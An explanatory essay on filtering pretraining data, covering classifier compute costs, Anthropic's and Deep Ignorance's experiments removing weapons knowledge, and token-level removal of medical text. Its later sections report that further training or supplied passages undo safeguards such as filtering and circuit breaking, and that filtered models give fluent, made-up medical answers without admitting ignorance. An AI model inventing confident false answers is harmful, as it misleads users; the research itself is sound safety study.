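FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives each page one score. Later classifiers often give many labels, so developers can select different datasets without running the classifier again. Labelling *Essential-Web v1.0* in twelve categories took about 90,000 chip-hours on AMD's MI300X, or a week on 512 chips. *propella-1* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that records 18 properties of each document. It labelled about 500 million documents in 3.5 hours on 3,936 Nvidia A100 chips. That is nearly 14,000 chip-hours, or about seven times as many per document as for Essential-Web, though the A100 is an older, slower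 chip.

Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon (2026) made the classifier smaller instead in *Unlocking Latent Value*. They had a 32-billion-parameter judge label 14 million pages and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the labels. They then trained a 73-million-parameter network that works from precomputed embeddings. It labelled pages 50 times as fast as the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with an overall loss in accuracy of 7.5%. Developers can therefore try a new selection within hours. Some of the best selections came from text that a general quality score had ranked too low to use.

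Developers still prefer a large judge for the sample, because the classifier also learns the judge's mistakes. For a German dataset, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to score 500,000 documents, after finding that newer judges with 27 and 32 billion parameters did worse on average. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), on medical text, used judges with up to 235 billion parameters. Training each small classifier took only 4 to 7 GPU-hours, far less than the labelling and reading.

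A filter can also work line by line, so a truth filter could delete one false sentence and keep the rest of the page. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label each line in 20,000 documents as clean or as a type of junk, such as a copyright notice. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to score every line in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The researchers removed 8% of the data at one threshold and 25% at a stricter one. On a sentence-completion test, small models trained on either version matched the best score of a model trained on the unfiltered data in about a third fewer training steps.

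The tree-based method of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, which groups similar documents and has the judge sample each group, doesn't use a trained classifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged up to 100 pieces of text per group, and less than 10% of all pieces. Judging a tenth of FineWeb's nearly 6 billion documents would still take more than a thousand times as many judgments as FineWeb-Edu needed. Models trained on the selected text did 1–5% better, in relative terms, than models trained on unfiltered text. They also did as well as or better than models trained on the FineWeb-Edu classifier's selection, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues call that comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different judges.

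For general quality, a filter that uses more compute is not always better. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared several filters by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on the text each one kept. The best filter was fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. The model trained on the text it kept averaged 30.2 across 22 tests, compared with 28.6 for a method that asks an LLM about each document and 27.5 with no such filter.

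*Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs even less compute because it uses no model. It counts how common each token is in the corpus and removes documents whose mix of common and rare tokens is unusual. On 6 billion tokens this took 0.25 hours, while a standard method that uses a small language model took 216 GPU-hours. Models trained on the result also did better on average across 20 tests. The method works well for finding broken text and lists of keywords, but it is unlikely to separate a false sentence from its correction, because the two have nearly the same mix of common and rare words.

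### Reading compared with training

The cost of a filter relative to training follows from a simple rule. To read one token, a model uses each of its parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so reading takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4 more, for a total of 6. If a filter with F parameters reads R tokens, and a model with M parameters trains on T tokens, then

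filtering cost / training cost = (2 × F × R) / (6 × M × T) = F / (3 × M) × R / T

When the filter reads exactly the text used for training, R / T is 1, and filtering takes F / (3 × M) times as much compute as training. A filter with 0.4 billion parameters adds 0.4 / (3 × 6.9), or about 2%, to the compute needed to train a model with 6.9 billion. A judge as large as the trained model adds a third. A 70-billion-parameter judge would use more than three times as much compute as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, and F should count only that part. The 235-billion-parameter judge for medical text uses 22 billion per token.

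These figures cover reading and a very short verdict. A judge that rewrites everything also has to process each token it writes, which roughly doubles the number of operations. Writing also uses the chips less efficiently, because the judge can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time.

The ratio of text read to text trained on, R / T, matters as much as the size of the filter. In the largest setting of Li and colleagues' benchmark, developers choose 276 billion training tokens for a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a raw pool of 15.7 trillion, 57 times as much text. A 0.4-billion-parameter filter would use about 2% as much compute as training if it read only 276 billion tokens, but about 110% if it read the entire pool. This is a good reason to remove duplicates and obvious junk first, as Li and colleagues do before they apply their classifier.

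A developer can spread the computing used to label a large corpus over several models. By the same rule, labelling Essential-Web took roughly four times the computing needed to train one of its test models, but the labels are public, so anyone can reuse them. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this point about its own labels, which took about three days on eight H100s. Labelling takes the same amount of computing however large the trained model is, so its share of the total shrinks as models grow.

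A keyword stage lowers R. In the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues, the classifier reads only the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the blocklist flags, and the blocklist itself runs at negligible cost on ordinary processors. They report that filtering added 0.83% to the computing needed to train their 6.9-billion-parameter model, while the rule gives about 2% for a classifier of that size reading everything. Their main text attributes the whole 0.83% to the classifier, but the breakdown in their appendix gives a different picture:

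| Step | Share of training compute |
|---|---|
| A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labels examples | 0.14% |
| The same model generates synthetic examples | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% |
| The classifier reads the flagged documents | 0.25% |
| Total | 0.83% |

The figure to compare with the rule's 2% is therefore 0.25%. Part of the gap arises because training took more compute than the rule assumes. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. This lowers the expected 2% to about 1.4%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the blocklist, which sent only 8.42% of documents to the classifier. If those documents had contained 8.42% of the tokens, the figure would have been only about 0.12%. The reported 0.25% fits if they were about twice as long as average, which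 is plausible because a longer document has more chances to contain two blocked terms.

More than half of the total went to preparing examples with a large model. That amount is fixed, so the same filter would add proportionally even less to a larger training run.

### The price in dollars

Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At that price, reading FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens once costs $60 million. Having the model also write a corrected version of the same length adds $300 million.

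A small open model, whose weights anyone can download, would be far cheaper. At an illustrative $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, reading the corpus would cost $1.5 million and rewriting it would add $6 million.

A filter may have to generate many tokens even if it doesn't rewrite the pages. Essential-Web's pages average about 1,000 tokens, so 15 trillion tokens would be about 15 billion pages. If Opus 5.5 wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the reasoning would cost $150 million, two and a half times as much as reading the pages.

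List prices are higher than what a developer pays to run its own model, because they include the provider's profit and the cost of keeping chips available to serve customers within seconds. Filtering isn't urgent, so a developer can run it in large batches when chips would otherwise be idle.

The training times that Li and colleagues report imply that an H100 performs about 420 trillion operations per second in practice. At that speed, a 70-billion-parameter judge would need roughly 1.4 million H100-hours to read 15 trillion tokens. At $2 per H100-hour, that would cost about $2.8 million, compared with $12,000 for the 6,000 hours for FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The same estimate isn't possible for Opus 5.5 because Anthropic does not publish its size.

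Even at cost price, processing a whole corpus can be too expensive, because the chips could be training another model or serving customers. Anthropic found its best judge for weapons-related text too expensive to run on everything. But a company as large as xAI could probably afford several hundred million dollars if it expected a much better model in return, so the price alone does not rule out Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus.

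### Why checking truth costs more than recognising a topic

A filter can often recognise a topic from a small part of a page. The small classifiers in *Repetition over Diversity* read at most the first 1,024 tokens of each document, and the medical filter in *Where Does the Signal Live?* measures the density of medical terms in the middle 512 tokens. A false claim can appear anywhere on a page, so a truth filter has to read the whole page.

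It also has to examine a page claim by claim. The method in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* removes incorrect claims from each document and merges the rest into a new text. Judging the page as a whole would take less compute, but a single verdict isn't useful for a page with one error among twenty correct statements.

Many claims also need outside evidence. If a 1,000-token page contains ten claims worth checking, and the judge reads 2,000 tokens of search results and writes 200 tokens of reasoning for each claim, it reads 21,000 tokens per page and writes 2,000. For 15 billion pages, this costs about $1.9 billion at Opus 5.5's list price and $44 million with the cheap open model, excluding search fees. Both figures are about 30 times the cost of reading each page once. The claim and token counts are assumptions, but most of the cost comes from looking up evidence, and repeating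 the check to catch the judge's mistakes would multiply the cost again.

A keyword stage helps less here, because no list of words separates false statements from true ones. A developer could still use keywords to find pages on a subject where errors are dangerous, such as medicine, and check only those. If those pages made up 8% of the corpus, checking them at Opus 5.5's price would cost about $150 million, compared with $1.9 billion for the whole corpus.

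The remaining way to save money is to train a small classifier on the judge's grades, as FineWeb-Edu does. Such a classifier probably works much less well for truth than for style or subject. It can learn to recognise lesson plans and advertisements from a sample of 410,000 graded pages, but it can't learn from that sample the facts on billions of pages the judge never graded. This is an inference from how these classifiers work, not a measured result.

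The available measurements show that small classifiers copy some kinds of verdict better than others. Henriksson and colleagues found that their classifier passed 14% of bibliographic references as clean text, but 39% of the lines that GPT-4o mini had labelled offensive or inappropriate. References have a recognisable format, while offensiveness has vague boundaries and often depends on context. GPT-4o mini processed up to 15 consecutive lines at a time, but the classifier processed each line alone. Offensive lines were also the rarest category, so a shortage of examples may explain part of the difference.

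Varshney and colleagues report a similar spread. Their smallest classifier lost only 2.1% in accuracy on how quickly a page's information goes out of date, but 17.4% on detailed document type. They attribute this to the classifier seeing only the start of each page, which is usually enough to tell whether the page is breaking news. A label for factual accuracy would depend on the whole page and on information outside it.

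Some existing filters include accuracy in their instructions, but only as one of several criteria. Busa-Fekete and colleagues' general-purpose prompt gives 40% of the weight to good language, 40% to informative content and 20% to safety and reliability together, so a fluent, detailed page with a wrong date could score very well. Varshney and colleagues found that selecting pages labelled "highly correct" helped with reasoning, mathematics and code, but the differences were smaller on MMLU, which tests more factual knowledge. The label may mostly pick out careful technical writing.

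A direct test would give the judge and its small classifier pairs of statements about facts missing from the graded sample, where the statements in each pair differ only in whether they are true. If the classifier did no better than chance, a truth filter could not replace the judge with a small classifier, as FineWeb-Edu did to reduce its reading to 6,000 GPU-hours. The developer would have to pay for a large judge to read every page that mattered.

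## Removing weapons knowledge: the Anthropic and Deep Ignorance experiments

A small classifier can recognise a text's subject, even though it may be unable to tell whether the text is true. In August 2025 two groups published experiments testing whether removing knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction from the training data also removes it from the model. One group worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The other, led by the research organisation EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, called its project Deep Ignorance.

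Each group trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and compared their answers. If the filter works, the model's answers get worse, at least on the chosen subject. The experiments are still relevant to whether filtering makes answers truer, because they measure how closely a model's knowledge follows its training data.

### How Anthropic chose a classifier

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in order to remove it from training data. The most expensive was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, a written description of what counts as harmful and ask it to flag documents. A cheaper option was to finetune a much smaller language model on labelled examples.

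Another method, which needed no description of harm, compared how well two models predicted the words of each document. One model was specialised in harmful text and the other was an ordinary model. If the specialised model predicted a document much better, the method labelled it harmful. The two methods that used the least compute were fastText, the simple word-pair classifier, and a list of names associated with weapons, which the researchers used to score each document by how densely those names appeared in it.

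Chen and colleagues had no documents with known labels for comparing the methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU exam. A version of the same model without safety training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified these documents best, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small finetuned model at 0.94.

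Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small model to filter it. They also tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, which should have made the filter more accurate, given the test scores. A model trained on data filtered by the small model alone scored lower on the weapons test than one trained on unfiltered data, but a model trained on data from the two-step filter scored slightly higher.

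Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real web documents differ from synthetic ones, so a judge that does well on synthetic documents may do worse on real ones. And what counts as harmful may be too subtle to describe in a prompt, whereas a finetuned model can learn it from labelled examples. The first explanation is easy to believe, since every test document was one model's answer to an exam question, while a corpus also contains forum threads, news reports and badly scanned papers. Neither explains why the score went up. Perhaps the second step removed much of the harmful text and the remaining difference was due to chance.

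Adding the list of names didn't consistently improve results either, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents that contained those names. Chen and colleagues therefore used the small model alone. They read samples of the documents it flagged, and these matched the material they wanted to remove. This is some evidence of precision, but it doesn't show what the filter missed.

Fact-checked claims are short and explicit, so tests on them could similarly mislead a developer choosing a judge for a truth filter. The developer might find out only after paying to train a model.

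### Why a fall of 2.9 points is a 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models in a pair were trained on the same number of documents. At the threshold they selected, filtering reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% (± 0.4 points) to 30.8% (± 0.4 points).

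They describe this as a 33% reduction. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing will get about 25% right by guessing. Chen and colleagues subtract that 25% before comparing the scores:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. On 1,000 questions, a guesser would get about 250 right, the unfiltered model 337 and the filtered model 308.

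Subtracting the score expected from guessing is reasonable, because filtering can't stop a model from guessing correctly by chance. But it makes a small change look large when the starting score is close to chance, and it magnifies the uncertainty. If both scores were at the ends of their margins, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

The calculation also shows that the unfiltered model had learned few of the answers. If a model guesses at random whenever it hasn't learned an answer, the unfiltered model's score of 33.7% means that it had learned about 12% of them, and the filtered model's 30.8% means about 8%. Anthropic calls the model "medium" in size. A larger model would have learned more without the filter, and might have learned more from the documents that the filter missed, so the same filter might not give the same percentage.

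At this threshold, filtering did not significantly harm the model's other abilities. The researchers tested general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, mathematics, and how well the model predicted prose and computer code. Only the mathematics results were erratic across the thresholds they tried, improving at some and worsening at others. When the filter was too aggressive, chemistry and biology declined first, as one would expect, since they are closely related to the weapons knowledge being removed.

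Chen and colleagues did not publish the share of text that the filter removed. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the remaining two thirds of the advantage came from harmful documents the filter missed, knowledge the model could work out from ordinary science, or skill at multiple-choice tests.

### The strong and weak filters of Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, who restricted their work to biology, published more about their filter. It uses a list of technical terms and a classifier that can review the documents the list flags. To keep ordinary science words off the list, they included a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers were in papers on the unwanted topics.

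The Deep Ignorance team also dealt in advance with the problem that Anthropic ran into. Almost all of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, which are very different from most web pages. They had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles, and had a larger model label about 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had flagged. The classifier was therefore trained partly on the kind of page it would later have to classify.

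All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion, which the researchers call the annealing phase, contained extra science and question-answering material. The models trained on filtered data used slightly more repeated text to make up for what the filter had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly compare two filters, strong and weak, which differed less than their names suggest. For the first 500 billion tokens, both used only the keyword list and removed any document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of about 410 million documents, or some 35 million. The filters differed only in the last phase, when the strong filter still removed everything the list flagged, 9.36% of documents. The weak filter sent flagged documents to the classifier, removed 4.96%, and replaced them with flagged documents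 that the classifier had approved, so that the model still saw a similar amount of science.

Another version used the classifier throughout training, which added 0.83% to the computation required. Its results were close to those of the other two.

A filter this broad removes a lot of harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues say it probably has a high false-positive rate, though they did not measure its precision on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They printed a few randomly chosen documents that even the weak filter had removed, including an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about making compiled software harder to reverse-engineer. Most of the removed documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites,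 looked like mistakes.

### Passing the exam without knowing the subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 questions. They first checked how well a model could score without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer was correct 46% of the time. Three larger models that were shown the four options without the question scored between 50% and 55%. People who write such exams tend to give the right answer away, for example by making it more careful and detailed than the wrong ones.

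This makes low scores hard to interpret, as well as high ones. The filtered models got 40% to 41% on the full set, less than a person would get by always picking the longest option. Chen and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions from WMDP and describe no correction for shortcuts, so part of their 2.9-point difference could come from test-taking.

O'Brien and colleagues made two better tests from the same questions. For the first, they discarded the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, leaving 868. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the discarded questions and 43% on the rest.

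The second test gives the model a question without the answer options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusting for length so that short answers have no advantage, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. Because the model never sees the answers together, it can't compare them and eliminate the odd ones out. This answer-completion test leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those whose answer is "all of the above".

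The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter had removed exam-style text, leaving them unfamiliar with the format. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on nearly 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents, with hazardous biology removed. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain much of the gap.

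### What the filtered models lost

The table gives the main results of O'Brien and colleagues. Guessing scores 25% on every test except the fourth, where it scores 50%.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, answer completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
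| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The measured effect of filtering depends heavily on the test, even when the models are the same. On answer completion, both filters reduced the model to roughly the level of guessing. By Anthropic's formula, the strong filter removed all of the model's advantage over chance and the weak filter removed 84% of it. On the multiple-choice questions in the table, the figures are 42% and 50%, respectively. On the full exam, shortcuts included, they are 46% and 42%, which is closer to Anthropic's 33%.

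The multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect is partly due to general exam skills. Ordinary biology in the training data may also help a filtered model rule out an option or two. College-level textbooks remain in the corpus unless they use two listed terms, and they cover much of the background to the unwanted topics.

Chance-level scores on the completion test don't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the test is hard even for models that have it. Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 72% on the full exam but 46% on answer completion. Better evidence comes from training the models further on the removed subject. Even after long training, the filtered models stayed behind the unfiltered one, whereas models that had only learned to suppress the knowledge caught up. The researchers also tried adding false documents about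 the subject, but this didn't reliably help.

Scores on the general tests barely changed, although the filters had removed more than one document in twelve. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher average, almost entirely because of its LAMBADA score. That gain is weak evidence that the filter improved the model, because LAMBADA scores also rose by about ten points when the unfiltered model trained on extra exam questions, so they seem to be sensitive to small changes in the training text.

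O'Brien and colleagues concluded from the small losses that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That is fair for broad abilities, which a model can learn equally well from the millions of pages that remain, but less convincing for individual facts. If the article on the cancelled basketball tournament was one of three pages that mentioned the event, a model trained without it may be unable to answer questions about the event, and these benchmarks would not detect the loss.

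The result is also strong partly because the subject has rare technical words, which make it easy to find with a keyword list. The researchers also chose the data mixture for the last training phase partly so that the unfiltered model would do well on the WMDP questions, which gave the filters something to remove.

The experiment didn't test what a filtered model says when someone asks about the missing subject in conversation. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions, and both kinds of test were multiple choice with four options. A chatbot built on such a model might admit that it doesn't know or might make something up. That difference matters a lot for truthfulness, and the data filter alone doesn't determine which happens.

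### Knowledge that arrives in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with a new exam. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on the removed topics. The questions had to be hard for a non-expert but easy for the same person with the abstract. They tested each model twice, once without the abstracts and once with the relevant abstract in its prompt.

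A filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to find an answer in a technical passage, which the model had learned from the rest of its training text. The small remaining gap may be due to the unfiltered model combining the passage with its background knowledge.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and the search software adds the text of the pages it finds to the prompt, much as the researchers added the abstracts. If the search can find a page with the missing information, the filter offers little protection. Real searches are harder than the exam, however, because the researchers always supplied the right passage, with nothing irrelevant or contradictory beside it. A model with a search engine has to write a suitable query, recognise a useful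 result and often combine several. A model that wasn't trained on the subject may be worse at all of these. The experiment didn't measure that, so it probably understates the effect of filtering on a model that does its own searching.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search would find the dangerous information, people could find it without the model. But the model can still help by explaining a difficult paper to someone who wouldn't otherwise have understood it.

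Deep Ignorance also tested a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains a model after pretraining so that its internal processing is disrupted whenever it deals with the chosen subject. Models with this safeguard did poorly even when given the abstract. However, further training can undo circuit breaking, and no tested combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

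Other controls have to deal with whatever a model reads. For a model that runs on the company's own servers, the case for also filtering the training data is that those controls sometimes fail, and a model without the knowledge can then reveal less. The company also decides what the model can search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a specialised database for approved users, such as biologists, and withholding the database from everyone else. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download and alter it, and the company has no such control. Filtering then matters more because it is one of the few safeguards that a user can't simply switch off, although the user can still attach any search tool.

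The ability to read web pages would also limit a truth filter. A model trained without a false claim can still find it online and repeat it, and may be less likely to reject it if the filter also removed the rebuttals. But search can also supply true facts that the filter removed by accident. When a chatbot answers by searching, the quality of the pages it finds and how well it chooses between them may matter more than whether the fact was in its training data.

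### What developers disclose about their own filters

Some companies say they filter hazardous text out of the data for models they release. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weight models, published in August 2025, that it had filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that OpenAI had hinted at filtering for GPT-4o too. She said large AI companies certainly had the means to filter data, but were so secretive that outsiders couldn't know whether they did. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

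O'Brien and colleagues looked at what several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had said about filtering by the summer of 2025. None had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they measured the effect.

The 2026 documents that cover the leading models' training data are hardly more specific. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the data went through the company's processing pipeline and names only one purpose, reducing personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form for European regulators, adds that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text "filtered for quality and safety". It also lists keyword rules and classifiers among the tools OpenAI may use to exclude illegal content. Illegal content is not the same as hazardous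 knowledge, since most of the biology papers that a weapons filter removes are legal to publish. The form names no hazardous subject and doesn't give the amount of text removed or any error rate.

Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it used several cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Opus 4.7, "including deduplication and classification". This description could cover a weapons filter, a quality filter or both. Chen and colleagues present their work as an experiment and don't say whether any released Claude model went through the same filter.

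The missing details also make it hard to settle scientific disagreements. Kyle O'Brien, joint lead author of Deep Ignorance, was pleased that Anthropic had reached similar results by different methods, but in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of informal posts, he found these successes hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. A filter can fail because it misses too much text, because the model learns the subject from neighbouring material, or because the model can use shortcuts on the test. To tell these causes apart, outsiders would need at least the filter's recall on real documents, the share of text it removed, and scores for two models that differ only in the filtering.

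## Removing medicine by document and by token

The weapons filters removed whole documents. A filter can also remove single words and keep the rest of the page, which should preserve more of the good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two approaches by trying to remove medicine while keeping biology, the subject closest to it. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous subjects, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

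Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medical, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. They based this boundary mostly on the topics of the medical exams they later used to test the models.

### One sentence, three filters

Suppose a report on a football match contains the sentence "The goalkeeper hurt her knee, so the team doctor gave her ibuprofen to reduce the swelling." Only the last five words are medical.

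Document filtering keeps or removes each document as a whole. A report that is mostly about football would probably stay, and the model could learn from it that ibuprofen reduces swelling.

Loss masking works on single tokens. The loss measures how badly a model predicted the next token. With loss masking, the model reads the whole text, but training ignores its loss on the medical tokens. If a text about a goalkeeper says that someone "gave her ibuprofen", the model isn't trained to predict "ibuprofen" there. It can still use the word as context, for instance when it predicts how soon she will play again.

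Token removal also ignores the loss on the medical tokens, but it replaces each one with a placeholder, so the medical words are absent from the model's input. This leaves a sentence that breaks off after "gave her", which is worse material for learning English.

Text can harm a model that reads it, even if the model isn't trained to predict it. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) tested this by replacing some words in the training text in a predictable way. Masking the loss on those words undid none of the damage, because the model still read them when predicting later words. Keeping the loss but marking the words as unreliable undid about 40%. The experiment used corrupted words rather than false claims, but it suggests that masking the loss on false sentences might not be enough to stop a model from learning from them.

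Radford already had reason to suspect that fragments matter, because GPT-2, a 2019 model he and his colleagues trained, learned some basic French from a few French phrases in English documents. Medical fragments are much more common in FineWeb-Edu, where only about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens by Rathi and Radford's count. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore left many medical fragments in the corpus and removed a lot of unrelated text.

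### Labelling single tokens

Asking an LLM whether a page is medical is easy, but token filtering needs a label for every word. Rathi and Radford got these labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many features respond to a recognisable topic, such as pharmaceutical research.

The researchers used an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature in words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the description whether the feature was medical. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 were left. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

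Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It combines two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading left to right and the other right to left. Reading in both directions helps because the words on either side of "virus" may show whether it concerns a disease or a computer. By the rule for comparing the compute used in reading and in training, running this classifier over the training text takes about 8% of the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model. For a model ten times larger, it would take less than 1%.

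The classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on educational web pages and 0.856 on a mixture of mostly academic papers. An earlier version, with two models of 61 million parameters, reached 0.880 on the web pages. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, reached 0.812. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

The document classifier had a higher F1, 0.941 on web pages, but was the worse filter. Its task was easier, and removing a page it correctly identifies as medical also removes every non-medical sentence on that page.

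### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford first varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained 521-million-parameter models on the rest. At the same loss on medical papers, models trained on token-filtered data predicted biology papers better than models trained on document-filtered data.

The researchers then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered one. For the largest models, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the filtered model's compute to match document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 to match token removal.

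These factors can be converted to model sizes. The researchers increased the amount of training text roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. By that arithmetic, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered 330-million-parameter model when documents were filtered, and about as well as an unfiltered 22-million-parameter model when tokens were removed. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the factor of 7,000 seems to rest on extending a trend line below that size. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute, and the factor doesn't mean that the answers were 7,000 times worse.

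For both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, because a larger unfiltered model learns much more medicine than a smaller one, while a larger filtered model gains less. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

Loss on medical text is a slightly unfair test of masking, because masking interferes directly with how a model learns to predict that text. The researchers therefore also trained the largest models to answer multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The main text reports no noticeable drop in scores on the subjects the researchers wanted to keep, but token filtering slightly reduced biology scores, according to the figure caption. Scores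 in other sciences and in the humanities did not drop noticeably.

Medical knowledge was also harder to restore after filtering than after RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject. Returning the largest models to the unfiltered model's loss on medical text took 1.5 times as many tokens of further training after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after token masking and 13 times as many after token removal.

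### Fluent answers about missing subjects

The Deep Ignorance experiments did not settle what a filtered model does when a user asks about the subject removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models as chatbots and asked them health questions that people often type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, fluent and factually correct.

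The size of the effect is unclear because the paper gives two different sets of numbers. According to the main text, token filtering made medical answers correct 10 times less often, and relevant and fluent 4 times less often. The figure caption gives up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for relevance and fluency. Medical answers got much worse by either measure, while answers to non-medical requests hardly changed. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

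One question was how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning caused by a bacterial toxin. The unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The model trained with loss masking answered, "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute to the development of botulism." The rest of its answer was similar and in good English. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained on filtered documents answered that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F.

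The second answer suggests that such errors come from text the filter leaves in. It had removed much of the text about colds as illnesses but left plenty about cold weather, and the model built its answer from that. The filter removed medical falsehoods as well as medical facts, but the models produced new falsehoods in their answers.

The paper prints 15 answers from filtered models to five randomly chosen questions, and none contains an admission of ignorance. Chat training is probably part of the reason, since it consists of hundreds of thousands of examples in which an assistant gives a full reply. A developer could train a filtered model to reply "I don't know", but the model would still be unable to explain what causes botulism.

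### Training a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether a chatbot needs some knowledge of medicine to refuse medical questions. Earlier work on toxic language suggests that it might, since models trained on less of it can be worse at recognising it. The researchers trained their chatbots to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

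The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Document filtering worked badly here, because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

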